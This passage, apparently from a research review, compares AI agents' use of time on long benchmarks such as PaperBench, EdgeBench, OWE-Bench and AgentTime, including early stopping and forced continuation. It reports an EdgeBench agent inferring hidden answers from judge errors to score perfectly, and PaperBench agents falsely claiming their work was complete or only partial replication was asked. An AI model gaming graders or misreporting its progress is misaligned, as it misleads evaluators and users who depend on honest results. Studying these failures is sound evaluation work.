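Raising a limit helps only if the agent keeps working. AISI's harness encouraged this by offering another attempt after each answer, but many harnesses let the agent end the run whenever it chooses. On three benchmarks with limits of 10 hours or more, agents varied widely in when they chose to stop, and some scores changed a lot when the harness prevented them from stopping early.

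### PaperBench: removing the option to finish

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent had to write code for a paper's experiments and a script to run them on a fresh machine. A language model graded the work against a weighted checklist that the agent never saw. The agent had one GPU and up to 12 hours, not counting time spent retrying failed calls to the agent's own model.

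A human expert would need at least several days for this work, and the instructions asked the agent to use all its time unless it had reproduced every core contribution. But every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early. Sometimes the agent claimed that the replication was complete, and sometimes it met a problem it could not solve. The most common justification was that the instructions had asked for only a partial replication. This was false, but the instructions did mention partial credit and warn that there might not be time for everything, which may have contributed.

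Starace and colleagues then built a second harness, IterativeAgent, without the command for ending a run. It also prompted the model to take one step at a time, because reasoning models such as o1 had tended to attempt the whole task in a single reply.

| Model | Score when free to finish | Score with IterativeAgent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |
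| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with the first harness and trailed it by 8.3 with the second. Claude had rarely stopped early with the first harness, so removing that option could help it little, and the new prompts probably lowered its score. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if the second harness had prevented early finishes without changing the prompts.

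The gain in o1's score came from writing more of the required code. With the second harness, o1 met 43.3% of the requirements for writing code, up from 19.5%, but only 4.5% of those for running it successfully, down from 5.7%. It matched none of the papers' results with either harness.

Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised o1's score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On a subset of papers with hourly snapshots, most of its progress came in the first hour, so preventing very early stops, or changing the prompts, probably mattered more than the long limit. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later capped similar agents at one hour for this reason. There was still much left to do, since the best human attempts on three of the papers reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

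### PostTrainBench: a clock the agent can check

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 10 hours and one H100, a powerful GPU, to train a small base model for a particular test. A base model can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and medical advice. The agent has internet access but receives no training code or data. Its instructions include the time limit and a command that shows the time left.

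In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training a model on about 203,000 coding examples, a job too long for the time limit. It timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The agent checked the clock, found it had 3 hours and 57 minutes left, and cut the data to 20,000 examples. The resulting model solved 28.7% of the test problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent checked the clock again and trained on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

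Opus 4.5 checked the clock regularly, but many agents stopped long before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex at medium reasoning effort averaged 53 minutes.

Among agents using the same harness, those that worked longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues therefore suggest that getting agents to use the whole limit could raise scores. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a more capable model may find more to try, and so work longer, and may also train better models in any given hour. Changing the reasoning effort of a single model gave mixed results. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex worked for 99 minutes instead of 53, and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked for about five and a half hours instead of four, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%. Neither change is much larger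 than the variation between runs.

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Opus 4.5 did not improve with limits beyond about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve up to 10 hours. With a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped well before 10 hours, so the team abandoned the experiment.

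The agents in these tests are no longer the strongest. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% under the same 10-hour limit, compared with 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study.

### EdgeBench: blocking early exits

*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's Seed research group released in July 2026, measures how much agents learn over a long run (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and would take experts an average of 57 hours each. An agent can test its work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback.

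EdgeBench's standard run lasts 12 hours. A stop hook keeps the agent working if it tries to finish early, and the harness restarts it after a crash. EdgeBench can therefore show what agents achieve over a full 12 hours, but not whether they would choose to work that long. The table shows the average of each model's best scores up to each time.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
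| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Every model had at least 69% of its final score after two hours, and none gained a full point in the last two hours. The ranking was the same at every checkpoint, so a two-hour cutoff would have preserved it if the agents had worked the same way.

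Zhu and colleagues fitted the averages with a curve they call a log-sigmoid:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^*β*)

Here *S*ₘₐₓ is the score at which the curve levels off, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time taken to reach half that score, and *β* determines how steeply the score rises. A curve through Opus 4.8's three scores in the table levels off at about 55 and reaches half of that after about three-quarters of an hour. It predicts a score of about 53 at 24 hours, so doubling the limit would add about two points.

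The proposed explanation is that solving one part of a task helps an agent solve others. If *x* is the share of the attainable score already reached, progress per proportional increase in time is *βx*(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be gained. The fitted curves match the data closely, and curves fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predict the rest of the 12-hour run to within one point. But three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the close fit does not show that the explanation is correct. Scores on individual tasks also rise much less regularly than the average, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

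One EdgeBench experiment gives better evidence that agents build on earlier work. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 in the best of six separate two-hour attempts. In AISI's Terminal-Bench tests, splitting the budget had helped, but EdgeBench's tasks have more room for gradual improvement.

MLE-bench allows even more time, but how much of it an agent uses depends heavily on the harness. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents 24 hours for each of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website. In two general-purpose harnesses, GPT-4o sometimes stopped within minutes and reached medal standard in 0.8% and 4.4% of competitions. A third harness, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out or it had made 500 attempts, and the model reached medal standard in 8.7%. AIDE was designed for Kaggle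 competitions, so persistence alone does not explain the difference. In June 2026, 24 hours was still the standard limit, according to *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026).

### Why agents stop early

An agent may stop because it thinks it has finished, cannot find an improvement, or misjudges the time. Any of these can produce the same short run, but they leave different signs in the log and need different remedies.

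| Cause | Evidence in the log | Information that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it has finished | It claims to be done although requirements are unmet | A list of the unmet requirements |
| Cannot find an improvement | Several attempts fail to raise the score | A hint about what to try |
| Misjudges the time | Its estimate of the time left, or of the next step's length, is wrong | An accurate clock and the durations of earlier steps |

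To separate the causes, an evaluator could save each run when the agent stops and continue several copies of it. One copy would receive only a request to continue, and each of the others would receive the same request plus one kind of information from the table. The plain request is needed for comparison because any message sent after the agent stops implies that it has more to do.

The existing evidence rules out some explanations in particular cases. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of 1,050 long tasks, and that it had submitted a final answer itself in 746 of those failures. In one task, it stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages, with about 90% of its allowed tool calls unused. It can't have lacked a next step, since 70 pages remained. It may have mistaken partial work for a finished answer, or given up on a tedious job. The model's success rate on a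 set of finance tasks also changed markedly when it ran in Codex, so the harness may affect when it stops.

A lack of ideas more plausibly explains o1's plateau on PaperBench, where 24 more hours added almost nothing. But a plateau does not prove an agent has reached its limit. On an EdgeBench task to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5's best score was 52.3 after four hours. It then found a better way to calibrate its model of the source and reached 59.7 within the next hour, and 67.0 by the end. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, so an agent that gave up after a few failures would have missed most of these gains.

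Lack of a clock alone can't explain why agents misjudge time, because PostTrainBench agents had one and many still stopped early. They may not have checked it, or may have overestimated how long another training run would take. Agents also make the opposite mistake. In failed runs of a puzzle game in *BAGEN* (2026), models that had used 60% of their budget still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could succeed within it. Such optimism leads to timeouts. An agent may also pace itself by the stated limit, as Cole and colleagues found on OWE-Bench, or be unable to fill an exact period on request, which *AgentTime* (2026) tests.

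Some runs end early because of technical faults. Claude Code can run jobs in the background and may send its last message too early, as if they would still finish afterward. Rank and colleagues added an instruction to wait for every job to finish before sending that message. On MLE-bench, some agents ended their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk. Evaluators should exclude such cases before concluding that an agent lacks persistence.

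### What forced continuation measures

On PaperBench, o1 scored 13.2% when it could stop whenever it chose and 24.4% when the harness did not let it end the run early. The lower score indicates what a user could expect after giving o1 the task and leaving it alone, so, as with unsubmitted code, it matters more if the agent will work unattended. The higher score is more useful for judging what a determined user could achieve, because a program that keeps asking an agent to continue is easy to write.

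The higher score still depends partly on how the designer has the harness keep the agent going. Zhu and colleagues compared three methods on 14 EdgeBench tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 26.1 with the standard stop hook and 27.6 when the harness repeatedly started a new session that read notes from the last one. It scored 31.8 when it set itself an explicit goal and could mark it complete only after checking the result. GPT-5.5's scores with the three methods differed by less than a point. Some tasks' scores rose and others fell, and some of GPT-5.4's results came from only one or two runs.

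Scoring rules also affect whether forcing an agent to keep working can lower its score. EdgeBench uses the best score so far, so an agent loses nothing if it later damages a good solution. PaperBench and PostTrainBench grade what exists at the end, so the agent has to know which version to keep. Some agents on the aircraft task worked past their best design and submitted a worse one. If the harness prevents stopping and keeps the best version, the agent no longer makes two decisions that a user might need it to make.

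Long runs also give agents more chances to exploit the grader. During EdgeBench's development, one agent made more than 400 submissions on a fluid-dynamics task and worked out the hidden answers from the errors the judge reported. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the tasks where they found such problems, but *Avalon-M1* (2026) still excluded some of the public tasks because of reward hacking or faults. A score that rises over many hours is therefore evidence of learning only if someone has checked how the agent achieved it.

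An evaluator can get both measures by running the agent both ways with otherwise identical prompts. PostTrainBench's leaderboard now lists some of these pairs, including GPT-5.5 left to stop on its own and GPT-5.5 prompted to continue whenever it stopped early. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the agent loses by deciding when to stop.

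## OWE-Bench: changing the limit and what the agent is told about it

OWE-Bench, the benchmark that includes the electric aircraft, lets agents stop at any time, unlike EdgeBench. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write AI benchmarks and training data, released OWE-Bench in November 2026. Cole and colleagues ran six models at eight limits, and the leading model changed as the limit grew. They also found that one model did better when its instructions stated a longer limit, even though it never reached the shorter one.

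### The tasks and their scores

The 26 tasks cover software (eight), scientific computing (seven), machine learning (six) and physical engineering (five). They include speeding up a database, training a language model to solve chess puzzles, forecasting storm surges and designing concrete buildings. The median limit is eight hours. As with the aircraft, the agent develops its solution on provided cases and the grader scores it on hidden ones. On the concrete-building task, the agent improves a procedure for sizing building frames, and the grader applies the procedure to ten unseen buildings.

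As METR did for RE-Bench, Cole and colleagues convert each task's result *r*, such as a cost or a speed, to a common scale:

score = (*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

Here *b* is the starting solution's result and *c* is a ceiling, an estimate of the best attainable result. An agent that improves nothing scores 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%. Results outside this range count as 0% or 100%.

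Some ceilings are harder to reach than others. Some are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle, and others are estimates, such as a concrete building 0.37% cheaper than the best known design. A score of 50% therefore means different things on different tasks, and it doesn't mean that an agent is half as good as a human engineer.

Mercor also chose the tasks for their difficulty. About 400 tasks passed its automated checks, and it accepted 26. It rejected a task if a leading agent, averaged over three attempts, got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. This filter removes tasks that agents can nearly finish within the limit, so agents probably have more to gain from extra time on the remaining tasks than on ordinary engineering work.

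### Eight limits, from minutes to hours

For the sweep, Cole and colleagues ran each task at eight time limits, starting at 1/128 of the full limit and doubling each time until they reached it. On an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is 3 minutes and 45 seconds, and the one-eighth limit is an hour. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed. Each model attempted every task four times at each shorter limit and eight times at the full one. The table gives average scores in percent at six of the eight limits.

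| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

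GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 27.6 to 22.1 at one-eighth of the limit, but Fable leads by 54.6 to 44.2 at the full limit. Fable overtakes Astra between one-eighth and one-quarter of the limit, which is between one and two hours on an eight-hour task. Opus also catches up with Sol as the limit increases, going from 12.2 points behind at one-eighth to 5.6 behind at half and level at the full limit.

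The reversal is spread across many tasks. At 1/16 of the limit and below, Fable beats Astra on at most 4 of the 26 tasks, but at the full limit it scores higher on 16. Mercor's leaderboard page, *APEX Benchmarks*, gives margins of error of 8.4 points for Fable's full-limit score and 7.7 for Astra's, so the two ranges overlap. But most of this uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, and both models attempted the same ones. Comparing the models task by task gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 17.1 points for Fable's lead.

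Each doubling of the limit adds about 5 points to the GPT models' scores throughout the sweep. For the Claude models, a doubling adds about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest.

Because of this difference, short runs are a poor guide to how the Claude models perform in long ones. Suppose an evaluator stopped the sweep at one-eighth of the limit and assumed that each further doubling would add as much as the average doubling so far. The evaluator would predict 42.2% for Astra at the full limit, close to the actual 44.2%, but 36.5% for Fable, which is 18 points too low, and would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

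Mercor's task filter used GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to judge difficulty, which may put those models at a disadvantage against Fable 5.2 in the comparison at the full limit. The filter does not easily explain why the Claude curves are steeper, though, because Opus was one of the four models and still gained 10.0 points from the last doubling, compared with 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol.

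Results at the shortest limits may also understate what the models could do in a few minutes. The sweep kept the leaderboard's settings, and Mercor lists all four Claude and GPT models on the leaderboard at maximum reasoning effort. Someone who needed a result in four minutes would probably choose a lower setting.

### Time used and runs cut off

The models differ widely in how much of the limit they use and how often the harness has to stop them.

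| Model | Share of limit used, at 1/128 | At 1/8 | At full limit | Runs stopped by the limit, at 1/128 | At 1/8 | At 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 85% | 86% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 27% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 70% | 75% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 95% | 75% | 18% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 74% | 56% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
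| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 86% | 74% | 62% | 9% | 1% |

Some figures exceed 100% because the harness checks the time only between the model's turns. The overrun is typically 4 to 15 seconds, which is noticeable in a run of less than four minutes. The overrun does not explain the GPT models' lead at the shortest limit, since their scores stay about the same when Cole and colleagues leave out runs that overran by more than 10%.

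An evaluator can't judge a limit by counting timeouts. Opus's score rises from 2.3% to 41.6% across the sweep, even though the harness stopped only 1% of its runs at the shortest limit and almost none at the others.

The GPT models work until the limit and make fuller use of the time. At the shorter limits, their median run spends 93 to 99% of its time on model calls, compared with 32 to 73% for the Claude models. The GPT models more often start a long command in the background and work on something else until it finishes, while the Claude models more often wait for it. Waiting two minutes for a test matters little in an eight-hour run, but it uses more than half of a run that lasts under four minutes. These waits probably contribute to the Claude models' low scores at the shortest limits.

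Astra also scores higher than the other models at every token count its runs reach, so faster use of the clock is not the whole explanation. At the full limit, Fable used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and Astra used 89 million. Fable overtakes Astra only when it uses more tokens than Astra does at any limit.

When the models are compared at equal cost, Sol scores highest at any cost between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt. Full-length attempts cost about $235 each for Astra, $105 for Fable and $52 for Sol. Fable leads when every model gets the full time, and Astra leads at equal token counts up to its own maximum.

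### Eight hours instead of four

The sweep changed the stated limit and the enforced limit together, as CLASHarness did with its step caps. For a model that works until the harness stops it, either change could raise the score. Opus normally stops well before the limit, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

Cole and colleagues compared Opus's runs on the aircraft and storm-surge tasks under different limits, with the same instructions apart from the stated time. They also tested GLM-5.3 on the aircraft task. The scores below are out of 100, before conversion to the leaderboard's scale.

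| Model and task | Stated limit | Average time worked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, aircraft | 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 43.4 |
| Opus, aircraft | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 54.5 |
| Opus, aircraft | 16 hours | 8.9 hours | 62.4 |
| Opus, storm surge | 4 hours | 2.3 hours | 46.6 |
| Opus, storm surge | 8 hours | 3.4 hours | 53.5 |
| GLM-5.3, aircraft | 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 15.3 |
| GLM-5.3, aircraft | 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 14.9 |

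Telling Opus that its limit was eight hours instead of four raised its score on the leaderboard's scale by 14.3 points on the aircraft task (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points on storm surge (3.6 to 10.5). No run in either comparison reached its limit, so enforcement cannot have caused the difference. Being told it had more time led Opus to work longer, and the longer runs produced better results.

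Most of the runs given eight hours finished within four, including 38 of the 48 on the aircraft. Stopping every aircraft run at four hours without telling Opus would have interrupted only the other ten, which would have had to lose about 69 points each to lower the average by 14.3. Telling Opus about a four-hour limit therefore almost certainly lowers its score more than enforcing one without telling it.

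The storm-surge comparison is good evidence because the team ran both groups at the same time. An outage stopped 49 runs partway through the first attempt, and the team reran the whole comparison under a rule it had written before seeing any scores. The sixteen-hour aircraft result is less certain. Doubling the limit from eight hours added 10.8 points, but the confidence interval is 2.1 to 19.3, and the team did the eight-hour runs three days before the sixteen-hour ones.

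On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and scored about 15 whether the instructions gave it eight hours or sixteen. With 24 runs at each limit, the experiment could have missed a small change in score, but it rules out a change in working time like Opus's.

But that result may be specific to the aircraft. Across all 26 tasks in the sweep, GLM used 80% of the allowed time at half the limit and 74% at the full limit. It worked almost twice as long when the limit doubled, even though the harness had stopped only 1% of its half-limit runs, so it seems to respond to the limit on at least some of the other tasks.

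These tests of a longer stated limit cover two tasks for Opus and one for GLM. They show that the stated limit can change a score even when it cuts off no runs, but they are too few to show how common this is across models and tasks.

### How Opus paces its work

Cole and colleagues read 720 Opus transcripts from five tasks to find out why it stops. On four of the tasks, including the concrete buildings, Opus reads its deadline in its first or second step. It later stops when too little time remains for another change and a full check. In one run with about 23 minutes left, it wrote that there was "not enough time for another change plus a full validation run".

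Opus keeps less time in reserve when the limit is shorter, but the reserve shrinks less than proportionally. On the concrete task, Opus used 84% of a four-hour limit and 79% of a two-hour one, which left about 38 and 25 minutes respectively. If it had kept 38 minutes both times, it would have used only 68% of the two-hour limit. This pacing explains why Opus uses a fairly similar share of long and short limits and almost never times out.

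It makes sense to reserve time for checking when a mistake in the last change could spoil the submission. But how much time the agent reserves depends on its estimate of how long another change would take and whether it would help. In a task that involved compressing a record of database changes into a shorter script, Opus stopped about an hour early because it thought little was left to gain. It had not tested its work on larger, unfamiliar data, and that weakness showed up in the hidden cases.

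On the aircraft task, the agent also has to ration its twelve test flights. Opus used all twelve in every run and typically submitted 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left. In one run, it explained that further changes would be hard to validate without more flights.

Opus used those flights more slowly when the time limit was longer. The median run made its twelfth flight after 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and after 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. With sixteen hours, Opus waited about four times as long between flights as it did with eight, and it kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last flight.

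More time between flights lets an agent study one result before deciding what to test next. This may explain the better designs, but the experiment did not test it by fixing the spacing. With the four-hour limit, Opus used up its test flights within an hour. The stated limit seems to have made it work faster at the expense of quality, even though it had no need to hurry.

GLM flew its twelve flights at the same pace under both limits and stopped about 16 minutes after the last one. On this task, it appears to finish because it has run out of flights, regardless of how much time is left.

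### One long run against two shorter ones

If an agent does better work in a longer run, splitting its time between several attempts loses some of that benefit. Cole and colleagues measured this loss by comparing one full-length run with whichever of two half-length runs scored higher on the provided cases. They repeated this randomized test 48 times for each of two models, Opus and Sol, on each of five tasks, for a total of 1,440 runs.

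The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the better of two half-length runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 7.2. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one, and choosing the better of two recovered 4.0 of those points. The results varied by task, and the table gives them in points on each task's original scale.

| Task | Loss from halving the limit | Recovered by choosing | Remaining loss |
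|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to read longer texts | 17.8 | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Concrete buildings | 9.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Aircraft | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Arranging a program's functions in memory | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Two short runs did not clearly win on any task.

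Imperfect selection is only part of the reason. In 69% of pairs, the run that scored better on the provided cases also scored better on the hidden cases. Even if the team had always picked the run with the better hidden score, two short runs would still have lost by 3.4 points.

On tasks with continuous scores, if an agent's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the better of two attempts averages about 0.56*σ* above a single attempt. One run of twice the length is then better whenever doubling the time adds more than 0.56*σ*. The longer run was better in this experiment because doubling the time added 9.7 points, while always picking the better of two runs would have added 6.3 (9.7 minus 3.4), which corresponds to a *σ* of about 11. Two runs could be better for an agent whose scores vary more or that gains less from extra time.

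Halving the limit lowered Opus's score by 10.2 points and Sol's by 7.9 on the original scale, although the two models used their time differently. Opus ended all 720 of its runs itself, while Sol used more than 97% of the limit in 86% of its half-length runs that had timing data. A short limit can therefore lower a score by cutting off an agent's work or by leading it to finish sooner.

One continuous run also did better on EdgeBench, but on RE-Bench the better choice depended on the agent. Cole and colleagues tested only a split into two runs, with one total length per task. With a longer total, progress within a run may slow enough that a second attempt would help more than continuing the first.

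### The midpoint and the extra hour

Gains shrink as a run goes on in the concrete and memory-layout tasks. The hidden score rose by about 9 points during the second quarter of a full-length run, but by only about 2 during the last.

On the same two tasks, Cole and colleagues compared the final result of a half-length run with a snapshot taken halfway through a full-length run. The half-length run scored 1.0 point lower, with a confidence interval from 4.0 points lower to 2.0 higher. Halving the limit did not make the agents noticeably more efficient. They seem to have done about the same work as in the first half of a full-length run and then submitted it. The team chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the result needs confirmation on other tasks.

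The team then took all 192 full-length results from these two tasks and gave each to a new run of the same model, which had one more hour to improve it. The average gain was 0.5 points, with a confidence interval of −1.0 to 2.0. Three of the four combinations of model and task gained between 1.8 and 2.9 points, while Opus lost 5.1 points on memory layout.

A longer limit from the start could still help. The agent in the new run had the earlier solution but none of the first agent's notes or memory of what it had tried, so it had to spend part of the hour learning about the work. It also could not change decisions that the four-hour deadline had led the first agent to make. On Storm surge, which also has a four-hour limit, Opus gained 7.1 points when it could plan for eight hours from the beginning. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

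Agents in the extra hour also had trouble recognizing when a change made things worse. In a second set of continuations, agents had instructions to check each change on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing improved it. They resubmitted the original in 18% of runs instead of 3%, but their average score was practically the same. In 87% of all runs that ended with a worse hidden score, the score on the provided cases had stayed the same or improved, so more checking on those cases could not have revealed the decline.

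The original runs had the same problem to a lesser extent. When an agent made several submissions, the last one scored about 2 points below the best on average, and almost 5 points below on the aircraft. So on a task without a pass mark, more time helps only if the agent finds further improvements and recognizes which version to keep.

### Comparing scores across limits

No fixed correction converts a score at one limit into a score at another. Going from half the limit to the full limit added 11.1 points to Fable's score and 4.0 to Sol's. A correction based on one model would be wrong for the other, and either could be wrong on different tasks. Someone choosing an agent should look at results for the time they can allow. On these figures, Astra is the better choice for a job like OWE-Bench's eight-hour tasks if the agent has only an hour, and Fable is better if it can run overnight.

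The same problem arises when evaluators change a benchmark's limits. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, for example, gives every Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three hours. For at least half of the tasks, that is 12 or more times the official limit.

Re-scoring a long run from its log at the midpoint gave a good estimate of a half-length run on the concrete and memory-layout tasks. For Opus on the aircraft task, the same method would give a score about 14 points higher than Opus achieves when its instructions give it four hours. Most of the eight-hour runs had already finished by the four-hour mark, so re-scoring them there would give nearly the full eight-hour score.

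Cole and colleagues recommend publishing the time used next to each score. Across the 14 models on their leaderboard, 91% of full-limit runs end with the agent's own final submission, and 7% reach the limit without one. The average time used ranges from 8% of the limit for Inkling to 95% for Astra and Sol. Time used doesn't show whether a model would work differently under another limit. To learn that, an evaluator has to change the limit in the instructions and run the agent again.

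## AgentTime: asking an agent to work for a set duration

The time limits on OWE-Bench are deadlines, so an agent may finish early. Sometimes a user instead wants an agent to work for a set duration. *your agents are not time aware*, a post that describes early work on the AgentTime benchmark, gives the example of someone who is going into a meeting and tells an agent to iterate on a task for the next two hours. The two hours are a minimum as well as a maximum, so an agent that stops after 20 minutes has not followed the request.

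*AgentTime*, which Michael Ofengenden and Maksym Andriushchenko released in October 2026, tests how closely agents follow requests to work for a set duration. It also tests whether they can forecast how long a task will take them and estimate afterward how long it took.

### The request and how the benchmark scores it

AgentTime has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, OSWorld 2.0, PaperBench and PostTrainBench. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to training a language model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own limits and ended each prompt with a short instruction to work on the task for "a full" *N* minutes or hours and complete it as well as possible in that period.

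Each agent attempted each task three times, in fresh sessions with different requested durations. Each duration was typically four times the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for a science question, and the longest for any task was 60 hours. The shortest request was often too short for the task, and the longest was often more than it needed. Agents could check a clock. The harness neither stopped them at the requested time nor prompted them to continue if they finished early. A hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest request ended 41 of about 2,000 runs.

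These hours are the agent's own working time, whereas METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. An agent asked to work for two hours may need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person a day, and then has to decide what to do with the remaining time.

The benchmark's main measure is a deviation factor. If an agent is asked to work for a time *r* and works for a time *t*, the factor is *t*/*r* or *r*/*t*, whichever is larger. A factor of 1 means the agent worked for exactly the requested time, and working for either half or twice that time gives a factor of 2. An agent's deviation is the geometric mean of this factor over its runs.

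The within-task slope measures how much an agent's working time changes when the request for the same task changes. It is the number *b* in

log *t* = *a* + *b* log *r*

where *a* can differ from task to task. A request 16 times as long multiplies the working time by 16^*b*. With a slope of 1 the agent works 16 times as long, and with a slope of 0 the request has no effect. Comparing runs of the same task matters because harder tasks came with longer requests. An agent that ignored every request would still work longer on those tasks and might appear to be following instructions.

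Claude Fable 5.1's runs on an optimization problem from a programming contest show why both measures are useful.

| Requested time | Time worked | Deviation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 2.8 |
| 40 minutes | 12 minutes | 3.3 |
| 150 minutes | 61 minutes | 2.5 |

The slope is about 1.04, so Fable worked longer almost exactly in proportion to the requested time. But it always stopped after 30 to 41% of that time, and the geometric mean of the three deviation factors is 2.8. Both measures are needed to see that the instruction had an effect but Fable did not follow it.

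### How closely three agents kept to the time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. A run counts as on time if it ends within 5% of the requested duration.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation | Within-task slope | Increase in working time when the request is 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
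| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 | 1.9 times |

Each agent had only one run per task and duration, so a result on any single task may be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the agents clearly differ, with 95% confidence intervals for the deviation of 1.11 to 1.25 for Astra, 1.59 to 1.95 for Sol and 2.68 to 2.99 for Fable.

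Most of Astra's misses are small overruns on the shortest requests. For a 75-second request, the 5% margin allows an error of less than four seconds either way, and a single step can take longer than that. Someone who mainly wants the agent to work long enough can ignore overruns. By that measure, 97% of Astra's runs, 87% of Sol's and 45% of Fable's lasted at least 95% of the requested time.

Fable worked longer than asked on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, where it typically used about 30% of the requested time. On one science question, it worked for a minute and a half when asked for 75 seconds, and for about half a minute when asked for 20 minutes.

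All three agents tended to overrun when the requested time was too short for the task. On one task with a one-minute request, Astra worked for 3.1 minutes, Sol for 7.5 and Fable for 10.1. AgentTime tells agents to produce the best possible result and to work for a set duration, but it doesn't stop them when the time is up, and they often prioritized the result. Its short requests therefore favored speed over correctness less than a hard cutoff would.

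### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents ran in Codex, so the harness could have caused Fable's low slope. The earlier post had attributed a fivefold difference in working time between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to the harness and reasoning effort. To test the harness's effect, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 questions and 16 longer tasks.

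| Model and harness | On time | Deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| Fable in Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| Fable in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |

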